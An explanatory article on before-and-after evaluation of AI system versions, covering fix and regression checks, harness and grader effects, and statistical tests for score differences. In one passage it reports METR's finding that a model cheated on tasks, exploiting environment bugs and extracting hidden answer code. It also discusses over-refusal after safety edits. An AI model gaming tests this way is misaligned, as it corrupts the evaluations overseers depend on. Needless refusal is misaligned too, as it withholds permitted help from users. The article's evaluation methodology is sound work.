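# Comparing the safety and reliability of AI versions: before-and-after evaluation, regression detection and composite scores

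## What does it mean to compare two versions of an AI system?

Comparing two versions of an AI system means running the same tests on it before and after a change and looking at how the results differ. Developers do this when they train a new model, reword its instructions or connect it to a new tool. Outside testers do it to check whether a developer has fixed a weakness they reported. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after changing code to catch regressions, which are behaviours that have become worse in the new version. The methods for AI systems are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

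An evaluation consists of items, or single test cases, such as a question to answer or a task to carry out. A run is one attempt at one item. The harness is the software that presents the items, supplies any tools, sets limits and records what happens. A grader scores each run, and can be a fixed rule, a program, another model or a person. The baseline is the earlier version and its results. Companies use some of these terms differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and a run a "trial". OpenAI's *Evaluations Example* uses "run" for a whole pass over the test data.

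### The parts of a version

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Users always interact with the weights in combination with instructions and surrounding software, and a version is one fixed combination of all three. An agent, a system in which a model works through several steps and uses tools to act, has more parts than a plain chatbot, and any test of an agent tests all of its parts together. The table lists the parts of an invented example, a customer-service agent for an online shop.

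| Part | What it is | A change to the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model | The shop moves to its provider's newer model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | An added line forbids the agent to reveal account data |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call | The agent gains the ability to issue refunds |
| Retrieval | A search step that fetches documents for the model to read | A new returns policy enters the document collection |
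| Safeguards | Checks and filters around the model | A filter blocks replies that contain card numbers |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on the provider's machines | The provider alters how it groups incoming requests |

A change in any row makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls for rerunning the test suite whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after any major update to the documents. The list omits serving software, perhaps because a company that rents its model over the internet can rarely see that software.

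### Was the fault fixed, and did anything else get worse?

Suppose testers discover that the shop's agent will read out a customer's address to a stranger who asks confidently enough. They record this as a finding, a distinct weakness that usually carries a severity grade such as critical or high. The shop's engineers add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent never to disclose account data to anyone who has not proved who they are. They don't change the model or the tools.

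The fix check reruns the items that exposed the leak. It should also include rewordings of them, since an instruction may block one phrasing of a request and let another through. The regression check tests whether the agent still does its other work, such as telling a customer who has proved her identity where her parcel is, processing refunds and explaining the returns policy. An agent that refused every request would pass the fix check but be useless. A milder form of this fault, over-refusal, is a common side effect of safety changes, in which the agent turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

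A sample test file from the software company Red Hat, also for a customer-support agent, mixes the two kinds of item. The agent should search its knowledge base when asked about returning electronics. It should use no tool when greeted with "Hello" or told to ignore its instructions and show every customer record. For items that test existing behaviour, Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any decline is a sign that something has broken.

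Salesforce researchers ran an experiment close to the shop's in *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They tested nine models as agents working with a simulated company's customer records, first with a standard system prompt and then with one that told the agent to decline requests for sensitive information. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of confidential queries that the agent refused rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its completion rate on two customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The edit was a partial repair at best, because the agent still did not refuse about three quarters of the improper queries. Completion rates did not fall for every model. GPT-4o mini went from no refusals to 62.9%, and its completion rate stayed at 8.5%, which was already low. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the percentages are dated, but the design of the comparison still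 applies.

Results from more recent models show how much the answer depends on the whole combination. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a store of invented account details and an email inbox to sort. Some messages were phishing, or fraudulent requests for credentials. Each was paired with a legitimate case so that the harness could measure both leaks and lost work. One safeguard was an instruction to release information only to trusted destinations, with their addresses listed. Compared with no added guidance, it cut leaks by 31.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6-luna and raised completion of legitimate tasks by 46.9 points. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it cut leaks by 10.5 points but lowered completion by 56.3 points. A team that tested the instruction on one model and then switched to the other would have learned very little about the system it was about to release.

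### Safety and reliability

Safety is whether a system avoids harm, and reliability is whether it does the same acceptable thing every time. If the shop's agent grants a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday, it is unreliable, even if it hasn't leaked anyone's data. An agent that handles every order correctly but always gives customers' addresses to strangers is reliable in its ordinary work but unsafe.

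Customers use an agent repeatedly, so reliability matters more than it would appear from a single success rate. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned both ideas into measurements and applied them to 15 models. They use "reliability" as the wider term and count safety as one of its dimensions, but they score the dimensions separately. For consistency they run each item several times and take the fraction of successes, p. The item's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all items. Five successes in five runs give 1; four in five give only 0.36. No successes in five also give 1, since the agent has behaved the same way each time, so a high consistency score does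 not by itself mean acceptable behaviour. For safety they use the formula

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations),

where a violation is a breach of a set rule, such as changing a booking without authorisation. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, scores 0.95.

These measurements can move in opposite directions. Rabanser and colleagues found that safety generally improved with model size, while smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more from one run to the next. The evidence comes from two benchmarks and relies on another model to judge violations, so the safety figures may contain errors. The shop's agent could likewise become safer but less reliable than the baseline after the prompt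 edit. It might stop leaking addresses but start accepting an order number as proof of identity in one conversation and rejecting it in the next.

A composite score, one number computed from several measures, can hide such a trade-off. Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness (steadiness when wording or conditions change) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

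### Why ordinary regression testing does not carry over

A conventional software test pairs a fixed input with an expected output. If the output differs, the test fails and a programmer looks for the bug. Several assumptions behind this method do not hold for language models, starting with the assumption that the same input gives the same output.

A model produces text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely candidate. But when Rabanser and colleagues ran every item five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it, results still varied. They point to tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, the number of other requests the server is handling, and the order in which its processors finish their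 work. Agents add further variation, and Chawla and Koul (2026) note in *Chronicle* that an agent's tools read information that changes and that a second run seldom repeats the same sequence of steps. Testers therefore measure a success rate instead of recording a single pass or fail. Red Hat sends each query eight times by default and compares the share of successes with a threshold. If the threshold is 85%, seven successes out of eight would pass, and five would call for an investigation.

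Many different answers can also be acceptable. "Your parcel arrives on Thursday" and "Expect delivery in two days" may both be right, but a test that compared the exact text would report every rewording as a regression. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes checking for broken constraints instead: new factual errors, weaker refusals and more leakage of sensitive data. The result then depends heavily on the grader, which can mistake an improvement for a fault. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

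Finally, the tested system may change while its owner does nothing. Most companies use a large model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive a reply. The provider can replace the model behind that connection without telling anyone. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) described this problem early on, in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using two datasets and four differently worded prompts. They counted every pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, which gave ten updates and eighty combinations of update, prompt and dataset.

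Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. One update lowered it by an average of 16.8 points on discussions from the programming site GitHub and raised it by 11.8 points on general web comments. The effect also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the web comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with one that included two worked examples. A developer who called the model by its general name would have switched versions without changing any code.

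Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, some of them in updates that improved the average. Some of these regressions could be run-to-run variation, so Ma and colleagues sampled twenty answers per input. They found that 63.8% of the regressions were on inputs where all twenty answers agreed, which is hard to attribute to chance. In the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, although these made up only 42.5% of the set.

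Ma and colleagues recommended that testers judge a version on slices, which are groups of related items, because single predictions flip too often to serve as tests and an overall average is too coarse to show where performance got worse. They also recommended recording prompt versions alongside model versions and designing tests that allow for varying output. The study covered one labelling task on models that are now obsolete, and most of its ten updates were changes a developer would have made knowingly, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often silent updates do harm today. The argument for slices has lasted better. *CASPER* (2026) builds on it and presents what it describes as the first practical, automated way to apply it.

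Developers can now often pin a model, which means requesting a specific dated version rather than whichever is current. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises logging the version identifier with every decision the system makes, but warns that hosted models may still change without notice. Such changes are hard to prove from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which database code generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently altered its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs would explain a single failure equally well. Only repeated runs on both days could have distinguished between these explanations.

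## How is the same evaluation run before and after a change?

Before the shop's engineers add their sentence about account data, they should write down what result would count as a repair. If they decide after seeing the results, they can justify accepting almost any outcome. They might require that the agent discloses no address in any run of the leak items, that it succeeds in at least 95% of runs when a customer who has proved her identity asks about a parcel, and that it refuses no more ordinary questions than the baseline does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* also calls for a decision rule for each threshold, such as blocking the release or sending it for further review. Without such rules, a team may not act on the results, even when the tests are good.

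Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, preregistered a study of agent harnesses, fixing the hypotheses, thresholds and main analyses before paying for the first run. Lencevicius later amended the plan, in several cases after seeing some results, and logged the date and reason for each change. The statistical code at first returned "inconclusive" for both main hypotheses because of technical limits, and the paper reports those verdicts next to the corrected ones. Readers can therefore judge how much the late changes matter.

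### Keeping everything else the same

Except for the part being tested, both versions should have the same items, harness, grader, tools, safeguards and limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). As a simple example, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public benchmark items with 50 queries per item, and keeps every request setting the same except the model name.

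The same token limit can affect two versions differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one counting problem, the June version of GPT-3.5 wrote much longer reasoning and sometimes reached the token limit before giving an answer. Testers should keep the limit the same and record how many runs reach it.

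It is easy to overlook whether both versions were tested with the same safeguards. If a team tested its baseline without filters and its new version with them, the filters would account for most of the difference in results. Evaluators may be given the same model in more than one form. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards (METR, 2026).

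### Running the baseline again

The team needs to rerun the baseline even if it has old results, because the provider may have changed its serving software since then, or a colleague may have edited the returns policy that the agent reads. Alternating between the two versions over the same few days tests both under the same conditions.

Running the unrepaired agent again also checks the test items, because it should still leak addresses. If it doesn't, the items no longer measure the leak, and a pass by the new version means little. Lencevicius similarly confirmed that a set of episodes tested whether an agent still had a fact it needed at a late step. When the harness repeated the fact at that step, the model answered correctly in all 160 episodes. When the harness withheld it, the model was right in 19 of 160, close to the one in ten expected from guessing.

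Running the baseline twice shows how much results differ when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues did this with a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version to 7.0%, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

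If the test items change, old results can't serve as a baseline. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it re-estimated Claude Opus 4.5's result on the new suite. The upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

### Resets, variants and transcripts

The harness should restore the agent's environment after every run, including orders, emails, files and any memory the agent keeps. Otherwise, the version that runs second takes a different test. For example, if the shop's agent refunds an order in the first run, that order will already have a refund in the second, and a well-behaved agent will decline the request. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs for each task, with the agent starting in the task environment each time.

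The variants in the fix check should be new to the engineers, who wrote their sentence while looking at the leaking conversations and may have fitted it to those cases. Examples are a caller who claims to be the customer's husband, the same request in Spanish, and an instruction hidden in a delivery note. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends turning successful attacks into permanent regression items, and warns that a fixed set of attacks goes stale. The variants should also be run on the baseline, because a variant that the old version already passes can't show that the repair worked.

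For every run, the harness should save the full transcript, including the instructions, replies, tool calls and tool results, along with the version's identifier and the time. If it saves only passes and failures, there will be nothing to re-examine when someone later questions the grader.

If the team needs to know what caused a difference, it should change one part at a time. Suppose the shop adds its new instruction and switches to a newer model in the same week, and the leaks stop. Testing the final combination is enough to decide on release. To learn whether the instruction stopped the leaks, the team must also test the old model with the new instruction and the new model without it.

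### Contracts, risk groups and gates

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, combines several of these steps in a release process for companies that rent their model. The company first writes a "production contract", which lists the behaviours its application requires and sets a measurable threshold for each. It then groups its test items by what a failure would put at risk, runs each item several times and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the group scores with the contract and sends the update for review if any group falls short. The company can then reword its prompts, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

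The worked example is an assistant that writes code for backend systems. Code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Replies in JSON, a format that other programs read, must be valid 100% of the time, and security checks must find no violations. An update that raised the database score to 99% but made one JSON reply in fifty invalid would improve the average but still fail, because it would miss the JSON requirement.

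The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts asking for login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand through Claude's web interface. Login and database functions were stable across models, while JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in a layer of data that the prompt had not requested. Some models added explanations when told to return only code.

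The trial shows that a small team can write such conditions and that they expose formatting failures, but it is weak evidence that the gates improve release decisions. The paper gives examples of failures but no pass rates for the groups, and it doesn't describe using a gate to decide on an actual update. Some of its comparisons are between small and large models, which a company would not treat as successive versions of one product. The researchers also couldn't see the exact model version or control its settings through the web interface, so they couldn't keep the rest of the system constant. They acknowledge that they set thresholds by intuition and had no principled way to tell whether their prompts covered the important cases. Some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, which makes a 100% threshold hard to interpret after five runs.

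### When the scoring rule produces the regression

A team can follow this procedure and still mistake a quirk of its grader for a change in the system. In the best-known case, Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent each reply directly to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June.

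The June version had started putting its code between rows of quotation marks, a common way to display code in a chat window, and the judge could not run replies that contained them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the result reversed.

| What the judge received | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
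| The code alone | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, objected that the test had counted added formatting as failure and had not checked whether the code was correct. It distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. In those terms, GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the test gave no evidence of lost capability. The scores for code alone support this reading. Chen and colleagues still regard the formatting as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only. The fall to 10% was a real regression for a company whose software runs the model's output directly, but a programmer copying code from a chat window would hardly have noticed it.

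Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, but *Test Before You Deploy* later cites the fall from 52% to 10% as drift "without any version change". It also omits the rise to 70%.

The choice of items led to a similar dispute. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, 500 of them, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The reply tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had merely switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differed because the reply used only products of two primes and left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even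 and therefore easy to recognise.

Scoring rules still have this effect on recent models. On the latest upgrade in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, instruction-following fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. METR reports an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human expert when METR expects the agent to succeed at it half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an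 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. All three come from the same runs, so a team that scored its baseline under one rule and its new version under another could report an enormous gain or loss that never happened. The team should apply the same rule to both versions and report the rate of cheating separately, since more cheating is a regression even if the horizon stays the same. METR adds that the harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

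### Re-scoring old transcripts

Graders sometimes need replacing, for instance when they contain a mistake or when a provider withdraws the model that does the grading. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the effect of switching to a newer model as judge in six model families. The judges decided whether passages of text were relevant to search queries. Major model overhauls could severely disrupt established evaluation set-ups, and the amount of disruption depended on the judge's prompt. A prompt called EXAM produced much higher regression rates than one called UMBRELA in nearly all the families. A judge therefore needs a fixed model version and a fixed prompt, as does the system it grades.

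A team that saves its transcripts can change graders without losing its baseline. It runs the old and new graders on the transcripts from both versions, which produces four scores, as in the GPT-4 columns of the table above. The team can then measure the change in the system by comparing versions under one grader, and the effect of the new grader by comparing both graders' scores for one version. For the June version of GPT-4, switching graders changed the score by 60 points.

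People should then read the transcripts on which the graders disagree, preferably without knowing which version produced them. METR follows a related procedure for suspected cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers check them and decide on any new scores before METR calculates a result. Once the team trusts the new grader, it should replace the baseline's old scores with the new grader's and note the date of the change, so nobody later compares scores from different graders.

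Re-scoring works only if the transcripts contain the information the new grader checks. If the shop's new grader checks whether a refund reached the order database, and the harness saved only the conversation, the team has to run the items again. That may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. A team should finish its comparison while it can still use both models.

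### When the calculation changes

The step from individual scores to a final figure is also part of the instrument. METR computes a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. METR fits h and β to the results.

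Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also applied a penalty that grew with β², which METR (2026) describes as a modelling mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so nearly all of its data come from tasks shorter than h, and a flatter curve through the same data crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones, although METR changed no models and ran no new tasks. A horizon of 10 hours might have become 8, and anyone who compared the old figure with a new one could have mistaken the difference for a regression. METR avoided this by recalculating every model's horizon.

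The analysis also included a case in which better results produced a lower score. METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's data. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply. A team that saw only the horizon would have concluded that an improved version was worse. Checking the success rate within each range of task lengths would reveal the error.

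### When the harness changes

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. Its scores compare the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two different harnesses. The Standard harness sends back the visible record of earlier turns, including any notes in the model's replies, and drops the oldest turns when the record grows too long. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes old turns, a step called compaction.

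The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses on "high", Astra scored 54.8% and 99.9%. It still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none". The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra was far better than its predecessor by either score, but the popular comparison credited the model with 37 points that came with a different harness and reasoning setting.

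GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary even more. On ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, it scored 13.3% in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 38.3% with the model's reasoning retained and compaction switched on. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% inside NVIDIA's agent software.

OpenAI recommends evaluating models with the settings it deploys in its own products. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but this is a reasonable way to predict how those products will perform. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface, and it now publishes both scores with labels. The shop should test in the harness its customers' conversations pass through. If a new model needs a new harness, the shop is changing two parts at once. Re-scoring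 old transcripts can't separate their effects, because an agent that remembers more takes different actions, which those transcripts don't contain.

Lencevicius's experiments suggest that forgetting a fact matters much less when the agent can look it up again. The OpenAI model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look up a fact the harness had dropped, but in only 15 of 200 when it could not. If the harness dropped both, the shop's agent could recover a delivery date from the order records but not a customer's remark that she will be away on Thursday.

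Lencevicius also investigated the ARC-AGI-3 gap by changing one component at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Scores under the two harnesses differed by 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap when the instructions included a sentence inviting the model to write notes for itself, but only 43% without that sentence. Sending back the model's private reasoning closed the remaining 57% in the second case, whereas only 14% was left to close in the first. The value of retained reasoning therefore depends on what else is in the harness, and a team that tests the components in only one order can easily credit the wrong one.

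These shares are rough because Lencevicius counted one run for each configuration and game, and the share for retained reasoning depends on a single run. Lencevicius also cites a developer in the benchmark's public competition who added one layer at a time to another harness. With almost every layer, the harness scored at or below the developer's baseline, and the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

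## How large must a difference be before it counts as real?

Suppose the shop's team runs 1,000 items once on each version of its agent. The baseline fails 40 and the new version fails 28, so the failure rate drops from 4.0% to 2.8%. Two equally good versions would also give slightly different totals, because answers vary from run to run and 1,000 items are only a sample of what customers might ask. The team therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

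The usual measure is the standard error, an estimate of how far a result typically lies from the true value. For a failure rate p on n independent items,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 0.62 percentage points for the baseline and 0.52 for the new version. If the team treats the results as two independent samples, the standard error of the gap is √(0.62² + 0.52²), or 0.81 points, so the 1.2-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors.

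By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a large sample, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, and this one does not. Its 95% confidence interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from a 2.8-point improvement to a 0.4-point deterioration.

### Comparing item by item

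That calculation ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same items. Matching the results item by item gives more information.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline passes** | 952 | 8 |
| **Baseline fails** | 20 | 20 |

On 972 items the two versions had the same result, which tells the team nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 28 items that changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a new failure as a fix, like the toss of a coin. The chance of eight or fewer heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives the p-value:

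p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036,

where C(28,j) is the number of ways of choosing j items from 28. The same 40 and 28 failures now count as a significant improvement, although the eight new failures may still matter to the customers who meet them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the paired comparison that also works for scores other than pass and fail. The team subtracts one version's score from the other's on every item and calculates

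paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / n).

In the example this is 0.53 points, which makes the gap 2.3 standard errors. Miller also shows where the gain comes from:

(paired standard error)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B,

where SE_A and SE_B are the two versions' own standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. An item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Here r is about 0.58.

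The totals alone are not enough for this test, because the same totals can produce very different p-values. If the new version had fixed all 40 old failures and introduced 28 others, p would be about 0.18, but if it had fixed 12 and introduced none, p would be 0.0005. Teams should therefore keep the result for every item. If a developer publishes only average scores, outsiders cannot run this test.

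### Random flips and real ones

Even the paired table can mislead if each version ran only once. Suppose the repair fixed 12 items that the baseline always failed, while another 12 items always fail in both versions and a further 32 fail at random half the time in each. A single run of each version would, on average, produce the table above, but eight of the 20 apparent fixes and all eight new failures would be due to chance.

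The same table could come from 28 permanent changes. Repeated runs separate the two cases. If the team runs a changed item 20 times on each version, an unstable item will pass about ten times on both, while a real regression might go from 20 passes to none. To save money, the team can rerun only the changed items, but it should then judge them on the new runs alone, because it selected them for their original results. Rerunning only those items also misses any item that used to pass every time, now passes 70% of the time, and happened to pass in its single run on the new version.

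In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They ran three open-weight models on 500 programming tasks, using two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. If a developer runs each version only once, a three-point improvement could therefore be due to chance alone.

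Small differences early in a run can grow. In one pair of attempts, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then worded the next thought slightly differently. One attempt searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Both attempts used a temperature of zero, which didn't reduce the spread between runs in this study and sometimes changed the agent's performance. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A team that does so may also be testing a system different from the one its customers use.

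### How many runs, and how many items?

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many complete runs of the 500 tasks each version needs. The figures below assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their data, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True difference | Runs per version, 5% level | Runs per version, 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 77 |
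| 2 points | 9 | 20 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

They follow from the formula

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²,

in which 1.96 sets the 5% level and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference that a team wants to detect quadruples the number of runs.

These run counts apply only to the 500 tasks in the study. If the team wants to know about similar tasks it hasn't tested, repeated runs can't replace additional items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express the two parts in one formula. With M items and N runs of each,

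variance of the average = (τ² + s²/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between items and s² is the average variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second part.

Milletarì and Kundu use simulated data to show how mistaking repeated runs for separate tasks understates uncertainty. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

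Miller's formula for planning a paired comparison includes both kinds of noise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here n is the number of items and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. ω² measures how much the true gap between the versions varies from item to item, σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference a 198-question test can detect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited runs would only reduce the minimum to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference requires more questions.

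The shop's test is more sensitive because few of its items change result between versions. With 28 changes in 1,000 items, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 points. If the true improvement is 1.2 points, an identical test would reach significance again only about 60% of the time.

Whether the choice of test items matters depends on what the shop wants to know. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The shop can use benchmark accuracy to check whether particular leaks have returned. To predict how the agent will treat customers, whose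 questions won't match the test items, it needs generalized accuracy, with its wider margin of error.

### Items that belong together

The calculations so far assume 1,000 unrelated items. Suppose instead that the team wrote 250 requests, each in four wordings, and that the four wordings always give the same result. The 20 fixes then come from only five requests, and the eight new failures from two. McNemar's test on a split of five to two gives p = 0.45, which is almost no evidence of an improvement. The standard error doubles because the test contains 250 independent observations rather than 1,000.

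Real groups usually agree only partly. Miller handles them with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. In each group, the team adds up how far the items' differences lie from the overall average difference. It squares each group's total and adds the squares:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared group totals).

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one when the items in a group are unrelated, because their deviations tend to cancel when summed, but it is larger when the items move together and their deviations add up to large totals.

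Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so clustering made little difference.

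Several runs of one item also form a group. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, and attributes Miller's threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly. The figure comes from different questions about the same passage, although the remedy is the same.

Ignoring such groups appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. To avoid this, the paper repeatedly samples whole questions at random, keeping all the rewordings of each question together.

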